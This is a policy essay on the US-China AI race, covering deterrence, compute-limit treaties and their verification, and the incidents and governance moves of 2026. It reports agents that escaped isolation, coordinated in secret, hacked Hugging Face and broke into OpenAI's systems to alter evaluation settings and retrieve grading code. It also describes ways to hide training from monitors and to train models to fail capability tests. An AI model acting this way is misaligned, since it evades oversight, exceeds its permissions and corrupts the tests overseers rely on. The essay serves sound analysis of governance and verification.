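Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI depend on what people measure. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. Bloomberg Intelligence, which compares performance, found that the Chinese shortfall fell to 6 percent in June, from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the shortfall at about 3 percent.

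The trend may not last. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. He cited American controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers against dozens of strong Chinese ones, so the United States could not secure its lead by outpacing one company.

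The best models often have similar test scores, so a model several months behind may score only a few percent lower. How much several months matter depends on the pace of progress. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, in the hours a skilled person would need. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

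At that rate, a model seven months behind the leader can handle tasks about a quarter as long, and one nine months behind can handle tasks less than a fifth as long. This estimate assumes Chinese models follow the same trend, and it applies best to work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks that need judgement; for example, METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful.

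AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge the estimate.

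### Why a narrow gap is not a stalemate

Two rivals can be level without being in a stalemate, because each may still expect to pull ahead, especially when progress is fast.

Roussel and colleagues model this situation with two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain everyone is about what superintelligence requires. When the states are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough, the only stable outcome is a race, since doing slightly less safety work could decide who wins. A state with a large lead can pause with less risk of losing, although its rival may then try to overtake it. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause, whatever the gap.

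In the earlier cases, though, rivals seem to have been more open to limits when they were closer to level. The Soviet Union agreed to discuss limits on missiles when it was catching up with the United States, and talks failed in 1946 and 1970, when the United States was well ahead. But by the late 1960s both superpowers already had enough missiles to destroy each other, and a few hundred more would not have changed that. The United States and China are close rivals for something that neither has. Being level makes it easier for them to agree on fair terms, but it also gives each side hope of winning.

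A better argument for a stalemate is that no lead in AI lasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so catching up is easier than moving ahead. A follower can also distil or steal the leader's work. Missile defence had a similar disadvantage, because adding offensive missiles cost less than defending against them.

But copying takes time, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage if AI improves quickly enough. If AI systems take over AI research, the leading state might also improve faster than anyone can copy. National leaders would have to be confident that this won't happen in order to treat the contest as a stalemate, and METR's findings make that confidence harder to justify.

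### Deadlock by sabotage

Technology has not produced a deadlock between rival states, but threats might. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will not let a rival build superintelligence. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

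They argue that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore disable the project first. They could start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on its cooling and power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at its data centres. A government that expected its rivals to respond this way would not start the project.

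Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in this position because data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage it. The three compare this vulnerability with the one the ABM Treaty preserved, and propose that governments agree not to fortify their data centres. They also want governments to say in advance which projects they would attack and how, and to build large data centres far from cities.

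*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to stop it. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, an advance in AI may look from outside like routine work at a data centre. A government might therefore attack too late, or attack a harmless project.

Cyberattacks might also be too weak. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very few have done severe damage, even in wars between countries skilled at them, and AI may help developers find and fix their own weaknesses. Missiles would then be the only threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The threat would become believable only late in the race,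 when leaders had the least time to check their information.

Even successful sabotage would not hold AI back forever. Better algorithms and chips reduce the computing power a given system needs, so developers may eventually not need the giant data centres that make good targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not want the standoff to last for decades, and hope the fear of sabotage will lead governments to accept inspections, which would show rivals that there is nothing to attack.

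Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject the idea, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war and they cannot say which danger is greater. Slowing AI down would at least give researchers more time to learn how to control it. Their more basic objection is that MAIM works only if each government already believes that superintelligence is either extremely dangerous or decisive, and that its rivals believe this too.

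Past sabotage has mostly hit countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear project, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The North Korean project continued anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

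## Could limits on advanced AI be verified?

An agreement to limit advanced AI would have to limit something inspectors can count. Software is a poor choice, because developers can copy or change it in minutes. As Lamberth and Scharre note, a state could pass an inspection and update its software after the inspectors leave, much faster than it could build another missile.

Most proposals therefore limit computation. Developers create an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers for weeks or months. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power.

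Governments could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs today if they let inspectors into data centres. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so the same limit would become harder to verify every year.

### What there is to check

| What inspectors would check | What outsiders can see | What needs inspectors or devices | What checking could expose |
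|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and their makers | A few large factories | Sales records, and tracking of each chip from the factory | Customers and orders |
| Data centres | The buildings, power lines and waste heat of large sites | The number and type of chips, and any small or disguised sites | Military and intelligence computing |
| Training runs | Little beyond total power use | Sensors, network monitors, code and logs | Training methods, data and the model itself |
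| Model capabilities | Only what the developer releases | Tests on the model | Unreleased abilities, such as hacking |
| Research | Publications and hiring | Interviews and resident auditors | Trade secrets and researchers' private affairs |

A few companies dominate chip production. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns, though China is building its own supply chain. Chips are harder to trace once sold. Smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers also use as a unit of computing power.

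An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Satellites can detect the site's power lines and cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. These are informed guesses that nobody has tested against a government trying to hide its chips. Aluminium smelters use similar amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit them to check for chips.

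Measuring what a model can do is harder than counting chips. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts AI with the INF Treaty, whose inspectors could use radiation detectors to tell banned missiles from permitted ones. No physical measurement shows whether a model could do serious harm. Evaluators can test it on tasks, but a developer that wanted to hide an ability could train the model to fail them.

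Research is the hardest part of AI development to observe. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps only hundreds of them are critical to the best models. Governments could keep track of many of these people, but they would be much less likely to notice a few researchers developing a new method on ordinary computers.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

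Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 they published a complete draft treaty, with a commentary on each article. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people continue to use existing AI. The limits on training are:

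- **Above 10^24 operations** (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), training is illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, training needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Below 10^22**, anyone may train a model without permission.
- **Further training of models that already exist** must stay below 10^23. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the main limit and had published many of them, so no treaty could recall them.

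Within 120 days, every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an owner of undeclared chips could not easily reach the banned amount of computation. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

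Most of these provisions have a precedent. Monitoring chip factories follows the INF Treaty's inspections at the gates of missile plants, and the promise not to interfere with satellites comes from the ABM Treaty. A 1974 American–Soviet treaty set a similar numerical cap, 150 kilotons, on underground nuclear tests. Taiwan, which is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections, could take part in a similar way. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can agree to such measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

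The draft also borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it makes them much easier to block. Each inspection needs consensus in a council that initially has only the United States and China as members, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Other countries would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The two great powers might refuse to join without a veto, but they are also the countries most able to build superintelligence in secret. Each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites to detect violations at the other's undeclared sites.

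At declared sites, the problem is that inspectors would see so much. A developer that wanted to train a model between the two limits would have to show officials all its code and data, and the treaty's technical staff would pass everything they learned to both Washington and Beijing. Inspectors could not remove storage devices, but they could remember what they read. The secrets would be less valuable than today's, because the approved list would exclude new methods. Even so, the same trade-off between transparency and security has blocked other agreements.

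### What exists and what is only proposed

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six mostly independent ways to catch a violation. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could use these three soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. A determined state could probably still get around the technical methods.

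Using several methods helps a great deal if they fail independently. If each of the six caught half of all violations, a cheat would escape them all about 1.6 percent of the time. But a secret data centre would have no sensors or taps, and its chips might be too old to have the security features. In that case only the three human methods would remain, and the cheat would escape 12.5 percent of the time.

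Researchers have built and tested the sensors on a small scale. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Given five seconds of data, their software was 97 percent accurate at telling training apart from inference (running a finished model) and from work unrelated to AI. Training stands out because the chip's power use dips each time it updates the model.

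Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training. The software detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth mixed small updates into ordinary use of the model, and the software detected it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised that rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would hold back even a cheat who escaped detection.

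To use the probe, inspectors would have to know in advance what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this by recording only the permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the first recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and miss it later without any sign of trouble.

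Each experiment used a single chip. At Kimpson's rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands at once, but neither experiment tested this. A rival's inspectors might also use the power probe for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals like power use to recover a model's design and internal numbers.

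The other technical methods are less advanced:

- **Network taps.** Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. Auditors could later demand some of the data and check that it matched. The team has not built the device, but expects a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.
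- **Security features in chips.** Cloud companies already use chips that can prove which software they are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial gap between these and chips that could resist a government with physical access to them.
- **Mathematical proofs.** A developer could in principle prove that it ran a particular computation without asking anyone to trust its hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the cost of producing such proofs as the main obstacle.

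Companies may test some methods before governments do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log every job on its chips so that auditors can check how much computing power goes into making models more capable. They think companies could cheat the basic version but extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This could show whether a company is keeping its promises, but it would be weaker evidence about a government that could order the company to keep a second set of records.

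### Why a limit on computation weakens

A cap on operations limits capability only as long as reaching a given capability takes about the same number of operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a cap that starts at 10^26 operations would have to fall to 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* after *t* years to hold capability constant.

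A lower cap also means that inspectors have to look for smaller data centres. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s would take about four months to perform 10^26 operations. The table shows how many H100s would be enough to reach the same capability in the same time at later dates.

| Years after the agreement | Cap that holds capability constant | H100s needed to reach it in about four months | Could outsiders find the site? |
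|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 | Probably |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 | Uncertain |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 | Doubtful |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 | Probably not |

If governments left the cap at 10^26, a developer could obey it and, after two years, train a model that would have taken 36 times as much computation at the start. If they lowered it, they would have to search for ever smaller sites. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold gains a year, under which governments would have to find sites of about 1,100 chips after two years. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

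The draft treaty bans research into more efficient training as well as large training runs, because otherwise the exemption for small groups of chips would soon become dangerous. If training became six times more efficient each year, then after two years 16 H100s could do in about 20 days what would have taken them two years when the treaty began. The limit on computation therefore depends on a limit on research, which is much harder to verify.

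A cap of 10^26 operations may already be too high, because it would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed this in early December. On 5 December, backslashN called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on checking computation, in a post on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that the strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" of them.

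Developers use computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run, and a cap on single runs does not limit the experiments. A limit on all the computing power a company uses to improve its models, which is roughly what Dean and Larsen want to measure, would cover both. It would also slow, but not stop, the discovery of more efficient methods.

Another option is to limit a result of training instead of the computation that goes into it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit on loss would not weaken as that stage became more efficient. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage,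 reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could keep its loss steady and still make its models much more capable. Inspectors would also need access to a model to measure its loss, so they could not enforce this limit on a model they did not know about.

### Breakout and withdrawal

Breakout time is how long a country needs to get what an agreement forbids after deciding to break or leave it. For a country without large data centres, construction takes most of that time. The fastest construction so far took about four months, but Finke puts the fastest plan at 12 months for a site that draws around a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

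The United States and China could break the limit without building anything new. With 100,000 H100s already in place, a country that expelled the inspectors could perform 10^24 operations in less than three hours and 10^26 in about 12 days. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so these are only the times needed to break the limit. Even so, other governments would have very little time to confirm what had happened, agree on a response and carry it out.

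Requiring notice of withdrawal matters only for governments that want to leave legally, because one that plans to cheat will not give notice. The two proposals differ on how long the notice should be. Finke recommends four months, so that members can respond to an outsider. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements. Scher and colleagues want 12 months, to protect the members who stay. During that year, the departing country would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. Afterwards, the remaining members could still sabotage or bomb any project they thought was aimed at superintelligence.

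A government that believed its survival was at stake would be unlikely to hand over its chips when it left the agreement. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The two proposals also assume different dangers. Finke's short notice period makes sense if the main threat is a country outside the agreement. In an agreement between the United States and China, the greater danger is that one of them will leave, which favours the longer period.

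Fewer available chips would lengthen the breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They reject this option because it would also end ordinary use of AI. Instead, countries could keep some of their chips on neutral territory, or use chips that stop working unless several governments regularly approve them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no prototype exists for a related system, in which several parties must approve a training run. Joint control would also let a rival shut down a country's AI in a crisis, when that country might need it most.

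### The closest earlier treaty

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to join biotechnology in the arms-control "dead zone". Limits on computation are an attempt to avoid this by controlling chips instead of software. Hatz describes proposals that treat chips like the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. The comparison works for finding and counting chips, but unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls sixfold each year.

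Of the five treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest match for a limit on large training runs. Big data centres are as easy to find as the radars that the ABM Treaty restricted. A radar's position and direction showed its purpose, but a data centre training an illegal model looks the same from above as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside, as they do at chemical plants, where private companies do mostly legal work with materials that could also serve a weapons programme. In both cases, inspectors can check declared sites fairly well but have much more trouble finding secret ones.

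The resemblance would fade as training became more efficient. The lethal dose of sarin has not changed since 1993, but after three years a dangerous training run might need only a few server racks. By then, verifying the limit would be more like verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. A ban on AI research would have that problem from the start, because a small team in an ordinary office could break it. The best evidence of a violation might come from a defector, as it did for the Soviet biological weapons program.

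## Is advanced AI feared as a common danger or as a rival's weapon?

By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a limit on how capable its AI systems may become. But several AI incidents that year alarmed people who build the technology and some people in government. Fear of fallout and nuclear war helped produce the 1963 test ban, so a bad enough AI incident might push governments towards a limit too.

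Whether people fear advanced AI as a common danger or as a rival's weapon depends largely on whom or what they blame for the harm. Parents worried about strontium-90 in children's milk no matter which country's bomb had produced it. A cyberattack that uses AI, by contrast, can make people afraid of AI itself or of the country that built the model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored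 the test, rather than to steal the answers.

Five agents also broke into OpenAI's own computers on 19 July. They used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research machines, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

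That autumn, people using AI agents also attacked many more computers. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) describes a British government warning of "a marked rise" since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than eight times the monthly rate in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) says many of these breaches probably involved AI.

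| Event | Harm people could see | Cause | Effect on rival powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout, 1954–62 | Sick fishermen, and strontium-90 in children's teeth | Clear: bomb tests | Reached both, and many other countries |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | No nuclear explosion, but leaders and the public feared war | Clear: nuclear missiles in Cuba | Threatened both with destruction |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | No injuries; the damage was inside computers | Clear that OpenAI's agents did it; a court may decide how far OpenAI was at fault | Two companies, neither of them Chinese |
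| AI-assisted cyberattacks, autumn 2026 | Breached systems in several countries | Mixed: people chose to attack, and AI made it cheaper | Widespread, but each side can blame the other |

The break-in frightened specialists more than the public. METR's investigation made the cause unusually clear, but a Chinese official could read its report as evidence that OpenAI was careless, without concluding anything about Chinese developers.

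The cyberattacks did more harm, but they are weaker evidence that AI itself is dangerous. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. A government can respond by securing its computers or by blaming a rival. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American companies needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A year earlier, Anthropic had reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used an American model.

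Some of the strongest fear is inside the companies. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Private alarm can matter if it reaches a head of government, as the alarms of 1983 seem to have reached Reagan.

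It is too early to say that the incidents of 2026 have failed to produce restraint, since the nuclear test ban came nine years after the first big scare over fallout.

### Aschenbrenner's race and Futerman's reply

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating AI as a rival's weapon in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and reach superintelligence soon afterwards. He thought the first country to build it could gain a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the US government to take charge of the work, protect it from Chinese spies and finish first.

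Aschenbrenner also took the danger of losing control of AI seriously. He argued that a large lead would make AI development safer, because only a country well ahead could stop for a few months to fix a problem. He thought a treaty was unlikely to hold, since a country that broke it could pull ahead very quickly.

Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, replied that the essay was helping to create the race it claimed to describe. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three described a race with China and only one clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity. The essay therefore focused on protecting the United States, and more from China than from superintelligence.

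Drawing on Sears, Futerman argued that this matters because once leaders accept that national survival depends on being first, they put supremacy ahead of safety. A pause or a joint international project then looks like surrender, and safety rules look like a distraction. The race can begin even if the rival is not trying to win it. Futerman also doubted that a government would slow down later, as Aschenbrenner hoped, because governments rarely do so when they treat something as a matter of survival.

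Counting words measures an essay's emphasis but not its accuracy about China. If Chinese leaders were already determined to reach superintelligence first, a gentler American essay would not stop them. Futerman's argument is stronger if they had not decided, because American preparations could then help persuade them to try. Soviet leaders did react to American programmes, but Stalin ordered his crash programme to build the bomb before anyone had presented him with a plan for international control.

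The record better supports Futerman's doubt about slowing down later. In 1970 the United States led by several years in missiles with multiple warheads, and it used that lead to deploy them. Futerman also had reason to worry about an essay by Aschenbrenner, a young man with no government post, because experts had influenced the decisions on atomic energy and missile defence. Aschenbrenner compared his circle to the physicists Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller. Szilard and Oppenheimer helped create the bomb and then failed to get it under international control, while Teller spent decades arguing for more weapons.

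### What Sears made of AI

Sears included AI among the ten cases in his dissertation, together with biological weapons, the ozone hole and global warming. He found that governments had come to treat AI mainly as a means to national supremacy.

The public record up to 2023 fits that judgement. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that AI could end the human race, and many researchers voiced similar fears. But governments mostly treated AI as a competition between states. In July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2021 an American national commission urged the United States to win the competition with China.

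Appeals on behalf of humanity gained support soon after Sears finished his work. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November, China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits on AI, so it would still count as a failure by Sears's demanding standard.

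Sears's three variables are mixed in 2026. The distribution of power is unstable, because the American lead is a matter of months and estimates of it keep changing. At home, people warning of danger have gained influence, since they now include the heads of the leading companies. Leaders' beliefs are the least favourable of the three, at least in Washington. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that people must keep control of the technology, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). If Sears was right that great powers must agree on a danger before they act together against it, this disagreement is a serious obstacle.

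### Can talk of a race create one?

A week after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, Leicht objected to the idea that national-security agencies would inevitably take over AI in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions from civilian and commercial actors to those agencies, a narrower meaning than Buzan and Wæver gave it.

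Leicht thought the prediction might come true because so many people acted on it. Leading AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors. Defence contractors could expect business. Safety advocates hoped that the language of security would appeal to Republicans. Others then adapted their proposals to the policy they thought was coming.

At the time, there was good evidence that security agencies had not yet taken over AI. American military contracts for AI were small compared with the defence budget, and when Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for data centres, he spoke almost entirely about civilian uses. Leicht warned that a takeover would hide information from outside experts and voters, damage a successful industry, encourage developers to cut corners, and be very hard to reverse. The history of nuclear weapons supports the last point.

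Leicht's doubts about an inevitable government takeover have held up fairly well. Private companies still build the leading American models and sell them to the public. But Washington now treats China's progress in AI as a security threat, more than it does AI itself. American officials routinely describe AI as a contest with China, and the government restricts what Chinese companies may buy.

### National security as a reason for restraint

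A government can also limit a technology to protect its own country. Leicht notes that Republicans have little interest in regulating a commercial product but might support making a strategic one safe and reliable. An official who cares only about the United States still has reason to worry about AI agents that run commands on their developer's computers.

The earlier treaties strengthen this argument. McNamara opposed a large missile defence, and Nixon gave up germ weapons, mostly for reasons of national security, so neither had to put humanity before his country. An American or Chinese leader could likewise accept a limit on AI because an uncontrolled system, or a rival's system, would be worse for the nation than going without the restricted technology.

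Aschenbrenner also wrote that once the United States was clearly winning the AI race, it could offer China a deal. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for rules on safety and the spread of the technology. He expected China to accept because it could no longer win. This proposal resembles the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. The INF Treaty is a more encouraging precedent for bargaining from strength, but it also took a change of Soviet leader.

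National-security arguments led to restraint when officials concluded that having the weapon or expanding their arsenal would not make their country safer. Few American officials said that about AI in 2026. When officials see the danger in a rival's AI, national-security arguments lead them to restrict the rival.

### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

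In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The domestic waiting period of two to three months is a large part of the average lead over China, which Epoch AI estimated in January at about seven months. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a rival that kept working during the wait could lengthen the tasks its models complete by roughly half to three quarters. Three such waits could use up the whole lead if China joined none of them. The actual loss would be smaller because companies could continue other research while they waited, but a government that fears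 China would still want a similar promise from Beijing.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules that would protect them from competition. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies could more easily afford evaluators and long delays than small ones. But a rule can still be useful when its supporters benefit from it. The chemical industry also had commercial reasons to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its help made inspections workable.

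The White House preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The name is misleading because the administration calls all AI "super intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that an executive order told federal agencies to adopt the term without changing the legal definition. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

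Some members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None is law. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### What Chinese officials say

In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on global AI governance. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on such risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The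 same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for every stage of a system's life.

Chinese diplomats also appeal to the common interest of humanity. On 16 November, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States and nine other countries had signed. She replied that AI was the common wealth of all mankind and that nobody should form closed, exclusive groups, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

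The *Qiushi* essay presents AI as a danger to humanity, as Fermi and Rabi did with the hydrogen bomb. Mao Ning instead presents AI as a benefit and American exclusion as the problem. Accepting her argument would give China more access to chips without restraining anyone's AI. Hobson and Corry's worry that a powerful state might present its own interests as everyone's applies directly to her argument.

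The essay is harder to dismiss, because a state that only wanted better chips would have little reason to warn its own party members about extinction. But an essay is weak evidence of what Xi would give up. China was still trying to close the gap with the United States, and its leaders had published no limit on how capable Chinese models could be.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

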